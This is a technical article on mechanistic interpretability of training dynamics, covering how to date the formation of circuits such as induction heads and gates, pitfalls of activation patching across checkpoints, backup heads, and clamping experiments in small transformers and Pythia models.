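Between steps 900 and 6,500, the heads that later formed the induction circuit had already begun to write to and read from the same part of the model's internal state, before any measurable change in their attention patterns or in the model's output reflected the circuit. This supports the view that the parts form early. It also shows how much the date can vary, because the first connection between the heads, the first previous-token head and the induction heads appear in three different stages, and a reader could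 date the circuit to any of them.

Unlike a progress measure, the LLC can be computed without knowing the final mechanism, but it gives less specific information. A boundary at step 8,500 shows that the loss around the checkpoint has changed in some way, and the researchers needed separate measures of attention to connect it with induction heads. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large changes to show up as separate stages, so a gate that affects a small share of predictions might not show up at all. They also point to later work that estimates the LLC for individual parts of a network, which would be better suited to finding a gate.

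There is also a theoretical gap, because the definition assumes that the parameters sit at a local minimum of the loss, and a network in the middle of training generally doesn't meet that condition. The estimates were stable anyway. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) offers a plausible but unproven explanation, which is that a checkpoint may be close to a minimum of a different loss that covers only the patterns the model has learned so far.

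The stage boundaries also depend on some choices. Hoogland and colleagues smoothed the LLC curve slightly, measured its slope against the logarithm of the training step, and marked the points where this slope was flattest and below a small threshold. On a logarithmic scale, a given slope per step matters ten times as much at step 10,000 as at step 1,000, so the same slow drift can count as a plateau early in training but not later. They found similar stages with other seeds, so the boundaries are unlikely to be accidents of one run. As with progress measures, the evidence is largely retrospective, and Barez and colleagues note that nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition before it occurred.

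### Rules for choosing a date

Even with a single agreed measure, the date depends on which part of the change counts. Onset, midpoint and completion are all reasonable choices. In the made-up attention head, with onset at one tenth and completion at nine tenths, they come out as follows:

| Measure | Onset | Midpoint | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention share | step 500 | step 2,700 | step 4,900 |
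| All ten answers right | step 4,100 | step 5,300 | step 7,300 |

The attention share has nearly finished rising before the strict test score reaches its midpoint. A researcher who compared the end of the rise in attention with the start of the rise in test score would wrongly conclude that performance improved before the head had learned which positions to attend to. Comparisons between a gate and a fall in loss should therefore use the same rule to date both.

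It can be hard to tell which rule a study has used. Kangaslahti and colleagues date the start of a sudden change to the step *t* at which this quantity is largest:

[*f*(*t* + Δ) − *f*(*t*)] − [*f*(*t*) − *f*(*t* − Δ)]

Here *f* is the curve and Δ is a fixed number of steps. On a rising curve, the quantity peaks where the rise begins. On a falling curve, such as a loss, it is negative where the fall begins and peaks where the fall ends. Unless the researchers reversed the sign, their "start" is the end of the drop. Using the end as the start would also affect how many changes they counted as coming after the average loss had flattened.

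Many studies use a simpler rule and take the first step at which a score passes a fixed level, but scores can later fall back below that level. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, trained small transformers on modular addition and needed to select checkpoints from before they had learned the task, with 95% accuracy on unseen sums as the dividing line. Some runs dropped below 95% again long after first reaching it, so a rule based only on the current score would have classed those late checkpoints as early ones. Truong reclassified 47 of the recorded points by using the first crossing instead.

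First crossings are biased early because a lucky test result can trigger them. Suppose a network's true accuracy is 90%, the threshold is 95%, and each checkpoint gets a fresh test of 100 examples. Each checkpoint has about a 6% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one of 20 passes is about 70%. Testing more often would then move the date earlier even if the network stayed the same. Requiring several passes in a row reduces the problem. Using the last crossing avoids it, but training the network for longer can then change the date.

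Plotting choices can shift the apparent date as well. A common way to smooth a noisy loss curve is to keep 99% of the previous smoothed value and add 1% of the new one, which delays the curve by about 100 recorded points. If the patching score plotted next to it is not smoothed, the gate will seem to come before the fall in loss even when the two coincide. A logarithmic step axis can make a gradual change late in training look abrupt. In a run of 100,000 steps, a change that takes up the whole second half fills only 6% of an axis that starts at step 1.

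### Why a date is an interval

If a gate fails the chosen test at step 4,000 and passes at the next checkpoint, step 5,000, its date is the whole interval between them, not step 5,000. No method can narrow that interval without extra assumptions about how the test result changes between checkpoints, and noise in the test can only widen it.

In large models, the interval between checkpoints can be longer than the time a mechanism takes to form. Du and colleagues saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. In the models that Olsson and colleagues studied, induction heads had formed by 5 billion tokens. If they formed as early in Du and colleagues' models, they were complete well before the first regular checkpoint.

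The uncertainty grows when a researcher compares the timing of two events. Suppose the gate first passes its test between steps 4,000 and 5,000, and the loss crosses its threshold between steps 5,000 and 6,000. The gate came first, but by anywhere from almost zero to nearly 2,000 steps.

With small networks, researchers can find a more precise date after training by repeating the run. Truong first trained each network without saving checkpoints, recording its loss, accuracy and overall parameter size every 100 steps. Truong then chose the interesting steps, retrained the network from the same seed with settings that made every calculation repeat exactly, and saved checkpoints only at those steps. Truong used a digital fingerprint of the parameters to confirm that the second run had reached the same state as the first. A researcher who sees a gate appear between two distant checkpoints could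 repeat the run in the same way and save a checkpoint at every step between them.

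## Whether a patching score means the same thing at every checkpoint

Researchers track patching scores over training by applying the same patch to every checkpoint and plotting how the network's answer changes. A rising curve shows a gate forming only if the patch tests for the same thing each time. But the rest of the network is also changing, so the same patch can have a different or even opposite effect a few thousand steps later.

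### A language model that first prefers the wrong name

The clearest example comes from the sentence about Mary and John that Wang and colleagues used to study GPT-2 small. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, followed this task through the training of Pythia, a family of open language models with 154 published checkpoints for each size. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should prefer Mary, the name mentioned once, to John, the repeated name. They measured

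logit difference = (logit of the correct name) − (logit of the repeated name)

and counted a prompt as right if the difference was positive, so guessing gives 50%.

In the model with 160 million parameters, accuracy fell to 31.7% at step 2,000, the low point that Dahiya and Blondin call the floor, and later rose to nearly 100%. The loss on a fixed sample of ordinary text fell from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000, so the loss curve did not show the dip. The same dip occurred in the models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, and in nine further runs of the 160-million model with different seeds, data orders or starting parameters. The floor in those nine runs averaged 27.7%.

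The model's preference for the wrong name was weak in absolute terms. At the floor, it gave the repeated name a probability of 2.4% and the correct name 1.2%, and on almost 99% of the prompts its most likely next token was neither name.

### The same patch with opposite effects

Dahiya and Blondin then patched the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to, at the second mention of the repeated name. In layers 3 to 5, they replaced it with the residual stream from a matched prompt that has another name there, such as "Alice gave a drink to".

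At the floor, this raised the logit difference by 0.95, from −0.75 to +0.20, so the patched model preferred the correct name on average. In the finished model, the same patch lowered it by 4.12, from +3.79 to −0.33. The state at this position had gone from hurting the answer to helping it. Someone who plotted only the size of the effect would see it grow fourfold and might conclude that one mechanism had strengthened.

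They also tried random replacements, which had the same overall size as the original state but pointed in a random direction:

| Position | Replacement | Change at the floor | Change in the finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second mention of the repeated name | matched prompt | +0.95 | −4.12 |
| Second mention of the repeated name | random | +0.92 | −4.13 |
| First mention of the repeated name | random | +2.15 | +2.08 |
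| Correct name | random | −3.54 | −9.06 |
| Token after the first mention | random | −0.82 | −4.45 |

Only the effect of patching the second mention changes sign, partly because of how the effect is calculated. The patched models have similar logit differences, +0.20 and −0.33, while those of the unpatched models are far apart, at −0.75 and +3.79. A patch that removes most of what distinguishes the two names leaves the logit difference near zero, so its effect is roughly the negative of the unpatched logit difference.

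That can't be the whole explanation, because a state can be harmful even in a model that is right more than half the time. Dahiya and Blondin also tested prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1723 to the year 17", which should continue with a number above 23. At step 1,000, the 410-million-parameter model got 55.3% of these right, but patching the state at the starting year improved its score by 0.10. In the finished model, the same patch lowered the score by 0.67.

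A random vector doesn't encode a name, so the close match between random and matched replacements shows that the effect came from removing the original state, not from inserting "Alice". The patch therefore localizes the effect to one position and a range of layers, but it doesn't show what the harmful information was or which component wrote it there. *Weight Patching* (2026) describes this limitation more generally, noting that activation patching finds where a signal becomes effective, which may be a place that only routes or combines the signal.

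Patching locates even the range of layers only roughly. In a separately trained model of the same size, Dahiya and Blondin patched each quarter of the network in turn, and all four patches helped, by 0.13 to 0.45.

A simple classifier could tell from the state at the second mention whether the name was a repeat. Dahiya and Blondin subtracted this information at the floor to test whether it caused the wrong preference. Accuracy fell from 31.7% to 23.0% as they subtracted more, though it should have risen if the information was the cause.

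### Copying heads before a suppressing head

To find the heads behind the wrong preference, Dahiya and Blondin replaced each of the 144 heads in turn on one set of prompts. They kept the 21 whose replacement raised both the probability of the correct name and its lead over the higher-scoring of two wrong names, the repeated name and an unrelated third name. They ranked these heads on a second set of prompts and then fixed the selection.

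For the test, they divided the remaining names and sentence templates into two non-overlapping groups. They computed each head's average output on prompts from the first group that had no repeated name. Then, on prompts from the second group, they replaced the selected heads' outputs with these averages and measured the effect. The separation matters because, among 144 heads, some will look harmful by chance on any one set of prompts. Using averages also avoids inserting a particular competing name.

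The replacement raised the logit difference at the floor by 0.80 in the 160-million model, 0.29 in the 410-million model and 0.38 in the 1-billion model. To test whether the effect was specific to these heads, the researchers assembled 200 comparison sets of heads from the same layers with similar attention and output. On a further set of prompts, the selected heads in the released 160-million model had an effect of 1.09, while no comparison set exceeded 0.06. In the separately trained model, the selected heads scored 0.319 and the best comparison set scored 0.316, so the evidence for these particular heads is much weaker in that model.

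They then tested whether the heads copy names by changing only the values that the heads read at the first mention of the repeated name, using values from a prompt with another name there. In the released 160-million-parameter model, the original name's logit fell by 2.0 and the substituted name's logit rose by 2.3, so the heads copy whichever name they read.

In the finished model, another head counteracts this copying. Dahiya and Blondin found that replacing this head reduced the model's preference for the correct answer more than replacing any other head. From the end of the prompt, it puts 93.4% of its attention on the second mention of the repeated name, and its output lowers that name's logit. When accuracy was at its lowest, the head put only 0.9% of its attention there. A thousand steps later, as accuracy recovered, it put 84.9% there.

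To see whether this head could have corrected the early model, they copied its finished query, key, value and output parameters into the same head at the floor and left everything else unchanged:

| Model | Logit difference at the floor | After the transplant | Share of the total improvement recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | −0.75 | +0.85 | 35% |
| 410 million | −0.70 | +1.88 | 68% |
| 1 billion | −0.54 | +0.98 | 41% |

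The total improvement is the difference between the floor and the finished model. Transplanting eight randomly chosen heads recovered at most 11% of this, so the benefit of mature parameters depends on which heads receive them. Multiplying the early head's output by 16 raised accuracy only to 36.3% in the 160-million-parameter model, so the early head was not just a weaker version of the later one. Other heads account for part of the remaining improvement. In the 410-million-parameter model, adding eight heads that promote the correct name to the transplant raised the recovered share to 88%.

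Dahiya and Blondin patched two GPT-2 models trained at Stanford. At the floor, step 1,500, replacing the future suppressing head changed the logit difference by only about −0.002, while replacing the output of the first MLP block raised it by 1.12 in one model and 1.47 in the other. A researcher who tracked only the future suppressing head would have concluded that no relevant mechanism existed yet, although the model already contained one that was pushing it toward the wrong answer.

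### What a score on the memory task could mean

Patched-subtask accuracy has a similar weakness, because Traylor and colleagues designed both of its tests around one finished network. Other networks, or earlier checkpoints of the same one, may work differently. This can happen even in small networks. Dahiya and Blondin trained two-layer transformers to copy the last of three symbols, except in the rare cases where the last symbol repeated the first and the right answer was the middle one. In all ten runs, accuracy on these exceptions fell below chance before recovering, and in nine of the runs the effect of a patch changed sign.

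On the memory task, a network might first learn the crude rule of answering "same" if any earlier "store" step has the same register and symbol, which gets 80% of the answers right. This network could do very well on the input-gating test. Suppose register 1 stores symbol 3 and then symbol 4, and the next symbol for that register is 4. The rule gives "same". If the researcher patches the latest "store" to "ignore", no stored 4 remains and the rule gives "different", as a real register would.

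Suppose the next symbol is 3. The right answer is "different", since 4 has replaced 3, but the rule wrongly gives "same". After the patch, "same" is the right answer, so the score counts the network's unchanged answer as correct. A network using this rule distinguishes "store" from "ignore", but it doesn't track which symbol is current. Its score could approach 100% well before it could do the whole task.

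Counting only pairs that the network gets right before the patch would remove the undeserved credit. Without that restriction, the score of a patch that does nothing depends on how well the network performs. The two sequences in each pair have opposite right answers, so an unchanged answer earns credit exactly when it was wrong to begin with:

score of a patch with no effect = 1 − (accuracy on the unpatched sequences)

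At 50% accuracy this is 50%, and at 98% it is 2%.

The lowest reported score, 49%, can mean different things at the start and end of training. At the start, a network could score 49% by ignoring its input. The finished networks in the study got at least 94% of the test answers right, so a patch with no effect would score at most 24%, even if only a quarter of all answers qualified as pairs and every error fell among them. A finished network that scores 49% must therefore respond to the patch in many cases, though not reliably in the way the gating account predicts. It could have a partial gate, or the patch could merely disrupt the comparison, among other possibilities.

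A low score could also come from a gate that the patch reaches only in part. Soni and colleagues found that the second summary of each step, at the answer's position, did not affect their analysis, but another network might read from it as well as from the one at the symbol's position. Their description of the score leaves open whether the patch covers the key at the answer's position. If it doesn't, patching the keys separately and together would distinguish the cases. In an idealized network, the answer would respond as follows when the patch changes "store" to "ignore":

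| Where the instruction controls access | Patch the symbol's key | Patch the answer's key | Patch both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol's position | changes | stays | changes |
| Answer's position | stays | changes | changes |
| Both positions, either one sufficient | stays | stays | changes |
| Neither position | stays | stays | stays |

If a network has two copies of a gate, closing one leaves the other open, so the network still finds the symbol. A network could therefore pass the test at one checkpoint, then develop a second copy and fail at the next, even though its gating had become more robust. A network that starts with two copies and later relies on one would appear to learn its gate later than it did.

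The last row does not rule out a gate, since the instruction could act through keys at other positions. Patching all the layer-1 keys at once would test this. If the answer still didn't change, patching the values could show whether the network reads the ignored symbol and discounts it afterwards.

Replacing the keys with random ones would be a useful control. If this turned "same" into "different" as often as the intended patch did, that part of the score would reflect disruption. Running the control at every checkpoint would give each score its own baseline.

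### Backup components and unnatural activations

Duplicated mechanisms are well documented in language models. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) re-examined the three main name-copying heads in GPT-2 small. When these heads are removed, other heads largely compensate. Removing them together with eight backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from removing each head alone.

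Backups are hard to find in an intact model. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component to any score that examines components one at a time. Their method therefore removes the main heads first and calculates, for every other head,

growth = (effect of removing it after the main heads) − (effect of removing it from the intact model)

The method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score computed on the intact model. It only works if the main heads are already known, so it could check a suspected gate for backups but couldn't find the gate.

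Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that backups switch on at all. They argue that these components are counterweights, which already oppose the main component in the intact model. Removing the main component removes what they were responding to, so their opposition disappears and they seem to step in. In their account, a component's contribution follows a straight line:

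contribution = *own* + γ × dose

The dose is 1 when the main component carries its normal signal, 0 when that signal is removed and −1 when the opposite signal replaces it. *Own* is the part of a component's contribution that does not depend on the dose. γ is the change in contribution per unit of dose, and it is negative for a counterweight. If *own* is 1 and γ is −2, the component contributes −1 in the intact model, +1 when the signal is removed and +3 when it is reversed.

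They tested this on true-or-false questions in four language models, and 68 of 81 components had a slope reliably different from zero. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at intermediate doses to within about 9% of the range. But on the name task in GPT-2 small, only seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule, so the rule may not entirely replace the idea of dormant backups. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports both kinds of change in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. As ten retrieval heads were removed one by one, the response of backup heads grew and the heads that suppress copying nearly stopped doing so.

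Both accounts imply that the effect of an ablation depends on components other than the one removed, which makes it harder to work out when a gate formed. If a backup forms 5,000 steps after the gate, the gate's measured importance will fall at that point even if the gate stays the same.

Another problem, raised by Ahmad and colleagues, is that setting a component to zero or to its average does not always produce a dose of 0, because the dose depends on the data and on the component's normal activations. Those activations shift during training, so an ablation could remove half of the signal at one checkpoint and all of it at another. The patches that Soni and colleagues used have an advantage here, because a swap between matched inputs is always a dose of −1 on Ahmad and colleagues' scale.

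Swaps can create unnatural activations, though. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. Suppose a network's natural activations are pairs of numbers that lie within a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural. A patch that takes one number from each can produce (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre.

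They also constructed a small network in which a patch changes the decision as predicted, but in some cases only through a unit that is inactive on every natural input. The patch then appears to confirm a mechanism that the network never normally uses. Such divergence from natural activations is often harmless, and they found it with several common methods without concluding that earlier results were wrong. Dahiya and Blondin's random vectors are certainly unnatural, but it is somewhat reassuring that their results agree with those from matched replacements.

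The patches on the memory task may create less realistic activations early in training than late. In the finished network, most layer 0 attention stays within a single step, so changing one instruction mainly affects that step's keys. Earlier in training, attention may spread across steps, so changing an instruction would also affect later keys. Patching only one step would then leave those later keys with information from the old instruction. No real sequence produces this mixture, and a low score might reflect it instead of the absence of a gate.

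### Tracing backward or searching afresh

Researchers usually find a mechanism in the finished network and trace its components backward through training. This takes little compute and measures the same heads throughout, but it can show only when the final components took on their roles. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) states this limit for its own induction-head results, which measure how soon the final heads appear and leave out early heads that later drop out.

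The alternative is to search again at every checkpoint. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) did this in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* for Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They estimated how much each connection mattered to a task and looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. On the name task, they found that heads can change function while the overall algorithm stays much the same. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 in layer 4 began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and stopped at about 30 billion. Tracing the finished circuit back through training would have missed this head's temporary role.

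This appears to be one of the heads that Dahiya and Blondin found in the same model. At 2.1 million tokens per step, 4 billion tokens is about step 1,900, just before the floor, and they list head 6 in layer 4 among the five heads that push hardest towards the repeated name there. Tigges and colleagues classed it as a "name mover", a head that copies the correct name in the finished circuit. A fresh search can therefore find an early component but mislead the researcher about what it does at that point, unless they also check whether it helps or hurts.

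Tigges and colleagues warn that circuits from early checkpoints, where performance is poor, are "generally not meaningful". The reason is their criterion, which requires a circuit to keep 80% of the model's average logit difference. This is a weak requirement if the difference is near zero, and if it is negative, the circuit has to reproduce a preference for the wrong answer. They tested the algorithm's stability only at checkpoints where all its parts had already appeared, so their finding doesn't cover earlier ones. It would still make sense to search poorly performing checkpoints for whatever produces the model's actual preference, right or wrong.

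Running a new search at every checkpoint also increases the risk of picking components that score well by chance. Using separate prompts for selection and testing, as Dahiya and Blondin did, protects against this. A researcher can check for backup circuits by removing the first circuit and searching again. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this in four models, for circuits that represent whether something is alive, and found no strong, compact backup. The search could still have missed a weaker or more scattered one.

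The two approaches work better together. A researcher can search at several checkpoints, then follow every component found through the whole run with one kind of patch, recording the sign of each effect. Dahiya and Blondin did something close to this in their separately trained 160-million-parameter model. They followed one set of copying heads chosen at the floor and one set of suppressing heads chosen at the end. The copying heads were reliably harmful from step 1,800, the earliest checkpoint tested, and the suppressing heads became reliably helpful only at step 6,000. In the released model, the copying heads eventually became helpful too.

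## Whether forming the gate causes the fall in loss

Even if researchers could trust a patching score at every checkpoint, a score that rises exactly when the loss falls would not show what caused the fall. The new gate may have lowered the loss. Another change may have both lowered the loss and helped the gate form. For instance, clearer information about the symbols would improve the answers directly and also make a gate easier to learn. Or the gate may be the last to form of several parts that are useless without each other. In that case, forming the gate would trigger the fall, but the length of the plateau before it would depend on all the parts.

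### What ablation leaves open

Even if removing the gate from the finished network makes the loss go back up, that doesn't show that forming the gate caused the loss to fall. Barez and colleagues point out, using induction heads as their example, that this test shows only that the network needs the head at that checkpoint, not that the ability developed because the head formed.

The earlier calculation with a storing rule and a reading rule shows the gap if the reading rule is instead complete from the start and only the storing rule has to grow. Removing either rule at the end of training raises the loss from 0 to 1, even though only the growth of the storing rule lowered the loss during training.

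An ablation can also make a structure look more important than it is. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) warn in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* that a structure may form early and become so entangled with other parts of the network that removing it does damage, even if the network no longer really relies on it. They had some reason to suspect this of attention to grammar in BERT, a language model from Google, because the strength of this attention did not correlate with the loss or with scores on a grammar test across 25 trained copies.

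To find out what delayed the fall in loss, researchers have to change the training itself. The most detailed experiments of this kind date from 2023 and 2024.

### Supplying parts of an induction circuit

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained an attention-only transformer with two layers of eight heads each. The network sees two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, then a third image that matches one of them, and has to give the matching image's label. Labels change at random between sequences, so the network has to look up the answer in the sequence, much as it would read a register, with the third image as the address.

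The network soon learned to choose between the two labels in the sequence, which gave it 50% accuracy. After a plateau, the loss fell suddenly to almost zero as induction heads formed, and accuracy reached 99.99%.

Ablating heads in the finished network was a poor guide to how it had learned. All eight heads in the second layer had become induction heads to some degree. Removing the strongest lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and removing any other barely changed it. But when the researchers trained networks with only one second-layer head active from the start, each learned the task later than the full network did. The extra heads had apparently sped up learning, even though the finished network could do without most of them.

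The researchers then divided the circuit into three parts: carrying each image to its label's position in the first layer, then matching the third image with the stored ones and copying the right label to the output in the second. They clamped some of these parts in an ideal finished state throughout training while the network learned the rest:

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Loss curve |
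|---|---|---|
| nothing | everything | plateau, then a fall over about 200,000 iterations |
| attention of one first-layer head | everything else | much the same |
| carrying | matching and copying | plateau, then a fall over about 75,000 iterations |
| copying | carrying and matching | short plateau, then a fall over about 50,000 iterations |
| carrying and copying | matching | nearly smooth |
| carrying and matching | copying | smooth, with no plateau |

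Matching and copying each improved steadily when the network had everything else it needed. The plateau and sudden fall returned when it had to learn two parts together. This is good evidence that each part's improvement depended on the other's. The researchers did not test the remaining case, in which the network learns only the carrying, so it is an assumption that this part would improve smoothly by itself.

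It matters that they supplied the parts throughout training. A cheaper test would be to take saved checkpoints, complete one part in each and measure the loss. The calculation with two rules shows how different the results can be. Both rules start at a strength of 0.01:

| Time | Ordinary loss | Loss with the reading rule completed only at this checkpoint | Loss with the reading rule complete throughout |
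|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

Supplying the reading rule from the start removes the plateau altogether, but completing it at time 2 helps little. The storing rule is still weak at that point because the network could not yet make much use of it. The small effect at time 2 therefore doesn't rule out reading as the problem. Singh and colleagues found a similar discrepancy in their network, where copying seemed to emerge suddenly when they perfected the matching at each checkpoint. For the same reason, transplanting a finished head into an early checkpoint, as Dahiya and Blondin did, doesn't reveal what held learning back.

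However, passing the clamping test does not show that the gate is the only cause of the fall in loss. Supplying the storing rule would remove the plateau just as well as supplying the reading rule. When learning each of several parts depends on the others, any of them can pass the test.

The data can also affect which part takes longest to learn. When Singh and colleagues increased the number of image classes, the network learned matching more slowly but not copying. Increasing the number of labels did the reverse. Both changes delayed the fall in loss, and nobody could have told from the loss curve alone which part had slowed down.

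Two studies from 2025 support the view that these circuits are enough to produce the fall. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* describes a small transformer's training with 19 numbers, three of which make up an induction head. When the researchers let only those three change, the induction head emerged in much the same way, if anything slightly sooner. The fall therefore didn't require changes in the other 16, which makes a hidden common cause less likely in that network.

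The other is *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025), a version of the study by Minegishi and colleagues in which accuracy rose in three jumps. Before training began, they removed everything from the network except the circuit from one phase. Each reduced network levelled off at the accuracy of the phase whose circuit it kept, and the one with the final circuit reached 100% in a "single step". This probably means one jump, not one parameter update, since the full network needed three jumps. The full network passed through the earlier circuits, but this result suggests that they were not necessary for reaching the last one.

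### Retraining one kind of component

Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024), in *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, reversed the design. They kept nearly the whole network in its finished state and made it relearn one kind of component. Their task was to fill in the gaps in a table of seven rows and seven columns, with about 30% of the entries hidden. Each row *i* and each column *j* has two underlying numbers, which determine the entries:

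entry(*i*, *j*) = *u*ᵢ₁*v*ⱼ₁ + *u*ᵢ₂*v*ⱼ₂

The table's 49 entries are determined by only 28 underlying numbers, so the visible entries are often enough to work out the hidden ones. The researchers used a small, four-layer version of BERT and gave it 256 new tables at every step.

For about 15,000 steps, the network copied the visible entries and output values near 0 for the hidden ones. Then the loss fell suddenly. After training, many heads attended to entries in the same row or column, and some skipped the hidden entries. The heads that skipped hidden entries worked somewhat like gates, because whether they read from a position depended on its content.

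At step 4,000, replacing all attention with equal attention to every position left the error on hidden entries unchanged at 0.2236. In the finished network, the same replacement raised the error from 0.0128 to 0.2183. The network therefore came to depend on its attention between these checkpoints. But putting the finished attention parameters into the network at step 4,000 gave an error of 0.2246, no better than before.

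The researchers then reset one kind of component to random values, froze the rest at their final values and trained again:

| Component retrained | Loss curve |
|---|---|
| Token embeddings, which represent the values in the table | no plateau |
| MLP blocks, which process each position separately | no plateau |
| Attention | plateau, then a sudden fall before step 15,000 |
| Positional embeddings, which represent places in the table | plateau, then a sudden fall just before step 40,000 |

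The plateau suggests that attention contains several parts that depend on each other to improve, which is plausible given that keys, queries and values are spread over four layers. If attention were a single part like the storing rule, it should have improved steadily once everything else was in place. The result complements the later moving-window study, in which supplying finished attention removed the plateau.

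Training one part of a network while the rest is frozen can create a bottleneck that doesn't exist in ordinary training. When only the positional embeddings were trained, the sudden fall in loss took more than twice as long to arrive as it had when the entire network was trained from scratch, so the embeddings can't have needed that long in ordinary training. The frozen attention layers could probably use only one particular way of representing positions, which the new embeddings had to learn. In ordinary training, the embeddings and attention layers can adapt to each other.

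### Suppressing attention to grammar

Chen and colleagues changed how strongly syntactic attention developed in BERT, a model trained to fill in hidden words. In this kind of attention, some heads learn to link grammatically related words, such as an adjective and its noun. In ordinary training, the loss fell steeply between steps 20,000 and 30,000, and syntactic attention rose sharply at the start of that fall. Scores on BLiMP, a test of whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones, improved suddenly a little later.

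To test whether the attention mattered, the researchers added a term to the loss:

training loss = usual loss + *λ* × (attention between grammatical neighbours)

A positive *λ* penalises syntactic attention, and a negative one rewards it. They trained three networks with each setting. After 100,000 steps, the averages were:

| Syntactic attention | Usual loss | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 |
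| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |

When syntactic attention was suppressed throughout training, it did not rise sharply and grammar did not suddenly improve. By step 300,000, the grammar score was 0.62, compared with 0.75 in ordinary training. Guessing would give 0.5, so the networks had still learned some grammar by other means. Encouraging syntactic attention made the loss fall sooner but left the final loss much higher, with no clear gain in grammar.

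Without syntactic attention, the loss bent sharply at about step 6,000, well before the usual drop, rather than staying on a plateau. It then declined more gradually. For a short time these networks did better than ordinary ones. Chen and colleagues call what these networks learned the alternative strategy, and think it uses the meaning of more distant words. Around the time of the bend, predictions improved first when the network was given a long stretch of text, and later with shorter stretches. Attention also depended less on how close a word was.

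The same could happen to a researcher who suppressed the gate on the memory task. Even if the loss still fell, the gate might have caused the fall in ordinary training, and the network might have learned another solution only because the gate was unavailable. The researcher would have to find out what the altered network had learned instead.

The best evidence for a causal link comes from runs where Chen and colleagues lifted the penalty partway through. After a brief suppression, syntactic attention rose earlier and more strongly than usual. Longer suppression delayed and weakened the rise, and eventually prevented it. Whenever the researchers shifted the rise in attention, grammar still improved after it. A common cause could explain why the two changes occur together in ordinary training, but it less easily explains why the improvement in grammar still follows the rise in attention when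 researchers shift that rise.

Penalising attention between grammatical neighbours also discourages attention to nearby words in general, because grammatical neighbours are often close together. Chen and colleagues accept that a closely related structure could cause some of the effects.

Changing the training loss can also suppress a mechanism. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) leaves selected tokens out of the loss to discourage copying in models with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters. It also describes an experiment on a 3-million-parameter language model in which giving certain tokens more or less weight in the loss could speed up, delay or prevent the formation of induction heads. Changing the loss avoids forcing an unnatural attention pattern on the network, but it may also change what else the network learns from those tokens.

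### When a supplied part opens another route

A clamp gives the network a part that it would otherwise have to learn. If the loss then falls sooner, learning that part was not necessarily what delayed the fall in ordinary training, as one of Singh and colleagues' own experiments shows.

One experiment fixed the attention of a single second-layer head and left the other heads free to learn. When the head attended only to the right label, the plateau disappeared, as expected. When it attended equally to both labels, the network did not use it and learned with the usual plateau. But when the head attended only to the *wrong* label, the plateau also disappeared. The network had learned to copy both labels and subtract the wrong one.

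Ordinary training on this task did not produce this solution. The researchers suspect that partly formed versions work too poorly for training to build on them. Someone who saw only the loss curve could have concluded that the loss could not fall until the network formed a head that attends to the wrong label.

Supplying a part can also remove something the network uses. Fixing one first-layer head to attend to the previous position made little difference, but fixing all eight slowed learning severely. Singh and colleagues think that some of those heads normally help with copying. When they supplied the carrying, they also kept the images and labels separate for the second layer, which made that layer's task easier than in ordinary training and may account for some of the speed-up.

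Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, reset parameters to random values so that the intervention would not supply a solution. Dong first trained Pythia models on plain text for so long that they no longer developed induction heads when given text with many repeated passages. Without a reset, none of six models recovered. All six recovered after Dong reset only the parameters for queries and keys, but none did when Dong instead reset those for values and the heads' outputs.

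Random queries and keys do not contain an induction circuit, so the models still had to learn the routing. The old queries and keys must have been hindering learning. This is unusually direct evidence that the part of attention that determines where it reads can hold back learning. However, these models had been trained for too long on other data, and the plateau in an ordinary run may have a different cause.

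In another experiment, Dong let networks learn some parts of a circuit through training and then measured how long they took to learn the rest. The task was to say whether the number of ones among several chosen bits was odd. Knowing all but one of the bits doesn't help, so every part is useless until the last one is in place. With three parts missing, the median time to learn them was 4,550 steps for a three-part circuit, 6,225 for a four-part circuit and 5,412 for a five-part circuit. This suggests that the time depends on what is missing, not on the circuit's size. However, the medians are very uncertain, since each one's 95% interval includes the whole range from 1,275 to 8,050 steps.

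Dong also found an unplanned shortcut. Networks meant to add up the last few tokens did so when there were two. With three or more, they used a formula that needs only two earlier positions, and the learning time stopped growing with the length of the sum. A change in when the loss falls is therefore hard to interpret without checking that the network has still learned the same mechanism.

### A clamping test for the memory task

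Soni and colleagues show that the loss and the patching scores change together on the reference-back task, but they report no experiment that holds the gate fixed during training. Their closest result is that networks learned three registers faster after training on two, but that early training also taught the networks to compare symbols.

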